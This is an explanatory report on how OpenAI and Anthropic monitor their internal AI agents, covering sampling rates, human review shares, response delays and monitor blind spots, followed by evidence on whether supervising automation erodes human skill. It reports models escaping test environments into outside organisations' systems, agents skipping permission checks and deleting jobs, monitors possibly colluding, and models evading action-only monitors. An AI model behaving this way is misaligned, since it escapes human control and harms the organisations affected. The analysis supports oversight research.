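Li used this method to tell whether the judge or the product had changed. After every five new items, the judge rescored one item from a set of 200 that humans had scored. If its scores on the old items shifted before the main alarm, or within 300 items after it, the software attributed the alarm to the judge. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the software correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

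The judge has to rescore the old items often enough. In another test, it rescored only one of the 50 old items after every 20 new ones, and the software wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. A company that made the same mistake might withdraw a good update.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Fixed tasks and human-scored outputs are most useful together. The fixed tasks should have results that ordinary software can check, such as whether the login page rejects an empty password. If the AI judge graded them, a change in the judge would look like a change in the agent.

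| Flags or low scores in live work | Results on fixed tasks | Judge's scores on old human-scored outputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Worse | Same | The model, prompt or tools changed |
| Rise | Same | Stricter | The judge changed |
| Rise | Same | Same | The agents are receiving different work |
| Same | Same | Same | No drift, a constant fault or a changed standard |

These are starting points for an investigation, because the fixed tasks may not cover the part of the agent's work that declined, and two things can change at once. An engineer should read some of the flagged trajectories before withdrawing an update.

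Only new human reviews can distinguish between the possibilities in the last row. The random samples described earlier can supply these reviews if the reviewers know the current rules and their own standards haven't shifted. The samples are too small to detect a slight rise in errors quickly, but a changed standard often makes a whole class of work wrong at once. If a new security rule makes 5% of outputs faulty, 60 random reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output.

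The old human scores need updating as well. After the security team changes its rule, a judge that still agrees with last year's scores is applying the wrong standard. Someone has to rescore the affected outputs and add examples of the new kinds of work. They should also keep the old set long enough to compare it with the new one.

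## How do AI companies review the work of their own agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI monitors to review what their agents do, and their staff read a very small share of what the monitors flag. Both companies have published figures on how much their staff read and how quickly they respond, but outsiders have had little chance to check these figures.

### From an agent's work to a human reader

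In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which it had been doing for five months. An AI monitor reads the full record of a conversation, reportedly within 30 minutes of its end, and grades suspicious behaviour by severity. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations received a moderate grade and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation received the highest grade, which is for problems such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently works towards a hidden goal.

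That clean record was a poor predictor of the following months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were taking a security test rather than doing everyday coding, so the monitor's results may have been accurate for the conversations it checked.

At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters out likely false alarms, an AI model summarises the rest, and people read about 50 trajectories, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite the company's August and September publications.

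Suppose the agent fixing the login page also copies a file of customer passwords to a public website. The review team can learn of it only if the monitor reads and flags that part of the run, the filter keeps the flag, and the summary includes the copying. Anthropic describes its summarising as "recursive", which usually means a model summarises a long record in pieces and then summarises the summaries. This process can easily omit a single bad command.

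People at Anthropic read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. OpenAI's 1,000 conversations in five months come to about 46 a week, so reviewers at the two companies handled nearly the same number, although Anthropic's agents seem to produce far more transcripts. Even at an hour each, 50 trajectories would take 50 hours, not much more than one full-time job. Anthropic could surely pay for more reading. The number probably depends less on the cost of reviewers than on how many trajectories the filter selects for them. If so, the review depends heavily on how well the filter works.

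### What share of the work do people read?

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so they worked backwards from the flags. The company says its monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand. If that comes to 100,000 flags a week, the total is:

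100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million, or 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

Fifty human reviews then cover between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the transcripts. For OpenAI, 1,000 escalated conversations out of "tens of millions" is between 0.001% and 0.01%. Many of OpenAI's alerts came from deliberate tests by its staff, so reviewers saw an even smaller share of the real work.

These are rough estimates. The Anthropic calculation covers only the company's most-used internal platform and combines figures from two publications. If reviewers were reading more by September than in August, the share would be somewhat higher.

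A share of transcripts may also be quite different from a share of the work. If 30,000 agents produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each agent would finish one every three to six minutes, around the clock. Either most transcripts cover only a small piece of a job, or many come from activity that Anthropic doesn't count among the 30,000 agents.

The estimate's largest omission is review by people outside the dedicated safety teams. An engineer who reads an agent's code before merging it is reviewing the agent's work, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of pull requests among the company's controls. The estimate measures how much of the agents' activity dedicated safety reviewers read. This is useful to know because an engineer checking a login fix has little reason to look for a copied password file.

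How well the monitors and the filter choose trajectories matters much more than the share reviewed, because reviewers don't choose the 50 at random. If 1,000 of 50 million transcripts contained something serious, a random 50 would include one of them about once in 1,000 weeks. Fifty chosen by a good monitor and a good filter could include dozens. The share also falls as agents do more work, even if the review is as good as before, so a tiny share doesn't by itself show that the review is poor.

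### Which activity do the monitors read?

Anthropic's monitors don't read everything either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's report, lists the monitoring rates for different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, while another also reads the prompt (the instructions and other material the agent was responding to).

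| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads | Chance that it reads at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All | 100% |
| Outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 40% |
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 94% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% |
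| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% |

The last column is calculated from the rates, assuming that software draws each item independently. Even at a 25% rate, an agent that makes ten impactful tool calls in a run will almost certainly have at least one of them read by the monitor, along with the prompt that led to it. According to the commentary, roughly half of the text that passes through agent software reaches this monitor at some point, possibly for this reason.

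Reading the prompt matters for a monitor because the output alone can show that an agent deleted a folder but may not show whether anyone wanted it deleted.

For this fuller reading, the AI monitor uses consequence-weighted sampling, which means it reads traffic more often when the possible harm is greater. It reads an impactful tool call, presumably one that can change or destroy something, 125 times as often as other tool use and 1,250 times as often as traffic with no sign of tools. Anthropic evidently judges an agent's actions to be more dangerous than its words.

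Possible harm explains the output-only rates less well. That monitor reads everything from common agent software but only 5% of other reasoning that shows signs of tool use, which could be just as dangerous. Cost and convenience probably affect the rates too, since it is easier for a company to attach a monitor to software that many employees share.

The rates are also a few months old and cover Anthropic's monitoring up to mid-July. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded the monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use of its frontier models.

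### Did the break-ins happen in thinly sampled traffic?

The commentary makes the doubtful claim that all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If true, this would be a serious criticism of how the company ranked its traffic.

According to the commentary, the higher rating was mainly due to AISI's July test, in which agents running Mythos 5 attacked real targets. AISI ran that test itself, so Anthropic's sampling rate for its internal traffic has no obvious bearing on it.

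The claim might instead refer to Anthropic's own security tests, in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. But Anthropic discusses monitoring during training and evaluations separately from its general account of monitoring internal use, so the 0.2% rate may not have applied to those tests either.

If the 0.2% sampling rate did apply, the monitor had only a 0.6% chance of reading any of the three runs in which Anthropic initially found incidents.

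### How long does it take to stop an agent?

A flag helps only once someone acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix.

In OpenAI's incident with the outside chatbot, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, a person started looking three minutes later, and it took another 2.5 hours to pause the agent. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. To save more, the reviewer would have needed to pause the agent before investigating.

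According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI expects staff who receive an alert to either quickly establish that it is false or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes. The chatbot run continued for five times that long.

Anthropic's routine reviews are slower, almost always taking place within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. A week is soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave but too late to stop a run that lasts an afternoon, so Anthropic depends on software to block actions as they happen.

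Pistillo and colleagues worry that a large incident would overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people could read 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. The example is too pessimistic as it stands. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%, and the filter would presumably remove many of them. Flags from one incident also tend to share a cause, so a reviewer who has understood ten of them may not need to read the rest. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

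The worry is more convincing when applied to the agents. They can keep working while people read, and if a blocking monitor refuses one action, they can try another. A company could have its software stop the whole run, but every false alarm would then end a run. Or it could let other AI agents decide when to shut a run down, which would be quicker but hand them more of the human reviewers' job.

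### Incidents found months later

The delay was far longer for the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, because no monitor flagged them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began reviewing its old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July.

That search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts and missed some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had taken place in January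 and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic ran its search of 481 million transcripts only after that. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the transcripts that showed any. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but not strong evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and the designers of this search already knew what those four looked like. It does show that software can search a very large archive cheaply once people know what to look for, as they did in July because of another company's accident.

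The blogger thezvi uses this history in *Anthropic Risk Report* to dispute the company's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. By his count, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The number is probably too high, because Anthropic described these as runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access. But the objection doesn't depend on the number, because Claude broke into real organisations' systems and the company's routine monitoring didn't reveal it.

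### The case for AI monitors

The companies' best argument for AI monitors is that people could never read this many transcripts. If a reviewer reads 200 transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, reading 50 million in a week would take 250,000 reviewers, and reading even 1% of them would take 2,500. Without AI monitors, nearly all of this activity would go unread.

OpenAI says that its monitor found every case that staff had reported, as well as unreported cases that might have escaped notice. The unreported cases are stronger evidence of the monitor's value.

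Anthropic also argues that monitoring needn't be perfect because, in thezvi's summary, a model would have to reason about a harmful plan many times before it succeeded once, and a monitor would catch at least one of those attempts. This is sound for behaviour that recurs in well-monitored traffic. If agents considered the same plan in 50 transcripts a week, a monitor that read a quarter of all transcripts would almost certainly read at least one of the 50, but a monitor that read 0.2% would have only about a 10% chance.

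The argument also requires the monitor to recognise a dangerous plan when it reads one. thezvi doubts that such a plan would look different from the everyday misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate. An agent that works around a restriction may only be trying to finish its task, or it may have a worse purpose. A filter that discards thousands of flags could easily discard both kinds of case.

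### Work that no monitor reads

Both companies qualify their claims about coverage. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" settings, and Anthropic's assessment of its coverage applies to its most-used internal platform.

An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when agents run without monitoring. According to the commentary on the *Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody had set up logging or monitoring for this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

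People found out about the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record of the run to confirm this. The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers. It is building more controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

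Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but withholds the details from the public version of the report. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Keeping the details private is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

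### Monitors that share the agents' blind spots

An AI monitor can read an entire transcript and still miss a problem. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, or even collude with them. At Anthropic, Claude models monitor other Claude models. If training has led all of them to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, the monitor may not flag it when an agent takes it.

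An older model used as a monitor is less likely to have picked up a fault that appeared in recent training, but it may not follow what a much more capable agent is doing. The commentary lists Opus 4.6 as the monitor for agents' reasoning, and thezvi describes the jump in ability from that model to Mythos Preview as several releases' worth. Using several models as monitors would help with both problems, as long as their mistakes differ.

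Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that frontier models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In another test, AISI told models to escape from weak simulated environments, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

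These results matter for Anthropic's sampling rates because the only monitor with full coverage of any traffic reads agents' outputs, including their reasoning, without the prompts. If the reasoning becomes less informative, that monitor will have much less information to use. A company could rely more on monitoring actions, but AISI's escape tests suggest that this is getting harder too, and AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

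The tests show that a monitor that worked well on last year's models needs testing again on this year's. They aren't evidence that agents hide their intentions in ordinary work, because the models in the escape tests were following instructions to escape, and being able to control written reasoning on request is different from tending to do it unasked.

### The human step that nobody has tested

The companies test their AI monitors. Apollo Research has inserted failures of varying severity into real trajectories to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated either the summarising or the human review, and OpenAI has not yet set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be.

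This gap matters because losses compound at each step. Suppose the monitor detects 80% of serious problems in what it reads, the filter and summary preserve 80% of those, and the human reader recognises 80% of what remains. The reader would then recognise only 51% of the serious problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the monitor read just a quarter of the relevant activity, the figure would be about 13%. These percentages are invented. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and Anthropic says it hasn't measured some of them extensively.

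The human step may not be close to perfect. Anthropic has reported that its reviewers dismissed some correct flags about flawed training tasks. Those reviewers had a different job from the people who read the 50 trajectories, but they also had to decide which of a monitor's many warnings to believe.

Outside review has not yet filled the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, although METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

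Anthropic plans to give outsiders much more access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will have evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Those evaluators could read in full a random sample of the flags that the filter discards each week. Even a few hundred would show whether the filter was discarding many serious problems.

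## Does supervising automated work erode the supervisor's skill?

Human review works only if the reviewer can recognise bad work, and an engineer who stops writing code and only approves what agents write could slowly get worse at this. The best evidence so far shows that people often learn less when an AI does the work for them, but the evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have is weaker. The main studies of both effects tested people who used AI help, not people who reviewed an agent's work.

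### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at running the plant by hand, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that maintained it. Machines also tend to fail in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than before.

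Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as manual control. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. She also pointed out that the people watching the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Many engineers who review agents' code today are like those first operators, because they learned to program before agents could do it for them.

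Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that companies often train models on human feedback, so a reviewer whose judgement has worsened could also approve bad work and thereby train the next model to produce it.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) puts the loss of practice into a mathematical model. Workers gain skill faster when they put in more effort, and lose it at a constant rate. AI help lets them put in less effort, so they gain skill more slowly. With only two skill levels, the share of time that a worker spends at the higher level is:

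share = λ / (λ + μ)

Here λ is the rate at which workers gain the skill and μ is the rate at which they lose it. Suppose μ is 1 a year, and AI lowers λ from 3 a year to 1. The share of workers who are skilled then falls from 75% to 50%. Suppose AI also raises a skilled worker's output from 100 to 105 and an unskilled worker's from 60 to 70. Average output still falls from 90 to 87.5, because fewer workers are skilled. If AI raised the unskilled worker's output to 80 instead, the average would rise to 92.5.

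These numbers are invented, and we can't use the model to work out which case is more common. But it shows how an experiment lasting an afternoon could find a gain from AI when the effect over several years is a loss.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and losing track

People use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. One is skill atrophy, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, an engineer who could once have found a security hole in a login page by reading the code may no longer be able to after two years of approving agents' changes. Another is that a new engineer who has always worked with agents may never have learned to find such a hole.

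A highly skilled engineer can also fail to judge a change because they don't know what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge observed that plant operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An engineer who takes over an agent's half-finished work may need similar time to catch up.

These problems call for different responses. Practice may restore a lost skill, a new engineer needs teaching, and someone who has lost track needs time to catch up. The problems are easy to confuse because a missed fault looks the same in each case. A reviewer may also just be tired, which a break might fix.

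### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known study of skill loss among experts working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The software switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations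 after AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The figures for individual centres after AI was introduced come from subtraction from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived | Change in percentage points |
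|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

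It is less clear whether the doctors missed anything dangerous. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at 0.06 per examination. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have failed to detect a drop of nearly half.

### What else could explain the fall?

The centres did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The second figure leaves out those first 100 examinations at each centre, so the true increase was probably larger.

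In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would help to test this.

The mix of patients changed too. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so they couldn't fully adjust for how likely each one was to have an adenoma. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences between patients a major concern.

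The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), below the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the first period. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI helped the Polish doctors nearly as much, their rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Busier clinics or healthier patients may have lowered the rate both with and without AI, or the doctors may have been searching so much less carefully that AI couldn't make up for it.

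Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may overstate AI's benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, the comparison group in a trial will perform worse than doctors who had never used it. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each comparison group had also used AI.

The result also depends heavily on the five female doctors, who account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The study's confidence interval treats the 1,443 examinations as independent, but a change in one doctor's habits or schedule affects all of that doctor's patients, so the true uncertainty is larger.

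Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with such long experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. An earlier laboratory study found that people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy images that AI was marking. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marks may search less thoroughly when there are none.

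In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

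In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and say that researchers still need to establish whether the effect is real. That seems right, because the study is good evidence that detection without AI fell at these centres but weak evidence about the cause.

### Did later studies find the same thing?

A Japanese study covering a much longer period found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at one centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, using cumulative sums to track detection over time. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better even without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

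This is reassuring, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some harm from AI. The same doctors also worked in both kinds of room, so the study had no group that never used AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to a different result in the Japanese data. Doctors found more invasive cancers and severely abnormal adenomas in the group without AI. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths that hardly matter.

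*Reply to Henry and East* reports that doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 severely abnormal adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The two groups were the same size, so the difference in adenomas is trivial. It looked larger in the published percentages, 4.6% and 3.0%, apparently because these are shares of all the growths found, and doctors found many more small ones with AI. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them. The group without AI may have included more people with cancer.

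The closest test of lasting skill loss came from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Over 5,013 colonoscopies, the study measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

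| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors' rate was slightly higher afterwards, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. The three inexperienced doctors who had started with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average.

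Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI encourages a habit of searching less, the habit may fade once doctors stop using it. This would also fit Osmani's view that the Polish doctors hadn't really lost a skill.

But the studies may conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which the Polish measure included, so it would not show a decline limited to finding small growths. The inexperienced doctors' last period came well over a year after their first, on average, so they may have lost some skill from relying on AI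 while gaining some from practice.

*Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, still found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians who had used AI.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

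If the same is true of programming, an engineer who works with agents for years might still write a correct line of code but find it harder to keep track of how a whole system fits together. A reviewer needs that understanding to notice, for example, that an agent fixed one login page without changing the shared login code.

Manual skill can fade too. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, who had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This can be consistent with Casner's findings, because a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly well enough.

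Both studies tested pilots only once, so neither shows how much any individual pilot's skills had declined. In Casner's study, pilots' thinking skills seemed to depend partly on how actively they followed what the automation was doing, which suggests that attentive supervision may be a form of practice.

### Programmers who learn with AI help

The strongest evidence about software concerns people who are learning something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

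Participants who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging. Finding out what is wrong with a piece of code, and why, is very close to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about debugging because they made more mistakes and had to fix them on their own.

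How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
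| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The two people with the highest average let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it, which is a lot like reviewing. But two people are far too few to rely on, and everyone chose their own approach, so better or more curious programmers may have been more likely to ask questions.

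The trial measured what people failed to learn, not what they forgot, and it tested them only minutes after the tasks. It also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users have to think less about what to ask. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Students and office workers

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews similar experiments, most of them with students. The results range from clear harm to clear benefit, and the kind of help the AI gave seems to explain much of the difference.

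In one trial with about 1,000 high-school students, a maths tutor based on GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

Some kinds of AI help improved people's own abilities. In a trial with 211 students, access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were largest among students who used the AI to explain ideas. In another trial, 968 adults practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts, and they improved a great deal. These adults did the work and the AI reviewed it, which is the reverse of a person reviewing an agent.

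There is less evidence about office work. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI, but not once they lost access to it. They had never learned data science, so their skill hadn't declined. Still, a company that made them responsible for checking an agent's analysis would be relying on knowledge they didn't have.

Surveys have found that office workers report putting less mental effort into tasks when they use AI, and that frequent users tend to do worse on measures of critical thinking. This is weaker evidence of skill loss, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, and reducing effort is often the point of a tool. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test what people can do without the AI.

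Someone also has to supervise the test, or AI use can hide a decline in skill. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. On one learning platform that Fan describes, students did better on unsupervised tests after ChatGPT came out but worse on supervised ones.

### How far does this apply to reviewers?

In most of these studies, people did a task with AI and then did the same kind of task alone. A reviewer of agents' work, by contrast, usually doesn't have to do the task at all.

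Colonoscopy is the closest match because the doctor is searching for something wrong, but the AI in those studies did part of the searching. The software equivalent is a reviewer who relies on an AI monitor to flag suspicious changes and then has to review changes without it. The Polish result is a reason to worry about that reviewer's skill. It is much weaker evidence of skill loss in an engineer who has stopped writing code but still reads every change closely.

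That engineer gets plenty of practice at judging code, perhaps more than before, but it is unclear how much good judgement also depends on writing code. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result suggests that writing code may matter quite a lot, at least while someone is learning. The result can't show whether an engineer with 20 years' experience needs to keep writing code to stay good at reading it.

Reviewers may also get little feedback. A programmer who makes a mistake usually sees the program fail, but a reviewer who accepts a subtle fault may never hear about it. Months of reviewing could make someone faster and more confident without making them better at finding faults.

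Fan points out that data on how people use AI mostly cover skilled workers, while the experiments mostly test learners. Counting conversations, even millions of them, doesn't show whether anyone became more capable. Companies that get good results from human review today may be relying on skills their reviewers built before agents existed, as Bainbridge's first operators did. Those results are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who start their careers with agents.

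### Why the loss may not matter

A reviewer sees many more solutions than they could write, including some they would never have thought of. Programmers have long learned by reading other people's code. The students who improved by asking for explanations, and the pilots who stayed mentally sharp by following the automation closely, suggest that reviewers could learn a lot from agents. But both groups were actively trying to understand, and a reviewer with a long queue may not have time for that.

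Some skills are safe to lose, but reviewers should keep the ones that help them recognise when an agent is wrong. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily correct small syntax errors with AI or a web search. Few engineers need to remember the exact spelling of a command, but they do need to know that a login page should reject a request with no password field. Otherwise they won't notice when an agent leaves out that check.

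The strongest argument against worrying about lost skill is that people and AI together may still do better, even if the people get worse on their own. Suppose AI raises doctors' adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points when it is working, lost skill lowers the rate by six points when it isn't, and the AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations. In 10,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 792 more patients because of the AI and miss them in six because of lost skill. In this example, refusing the AI to protect the doctors' skills would do patients far more harm than good.

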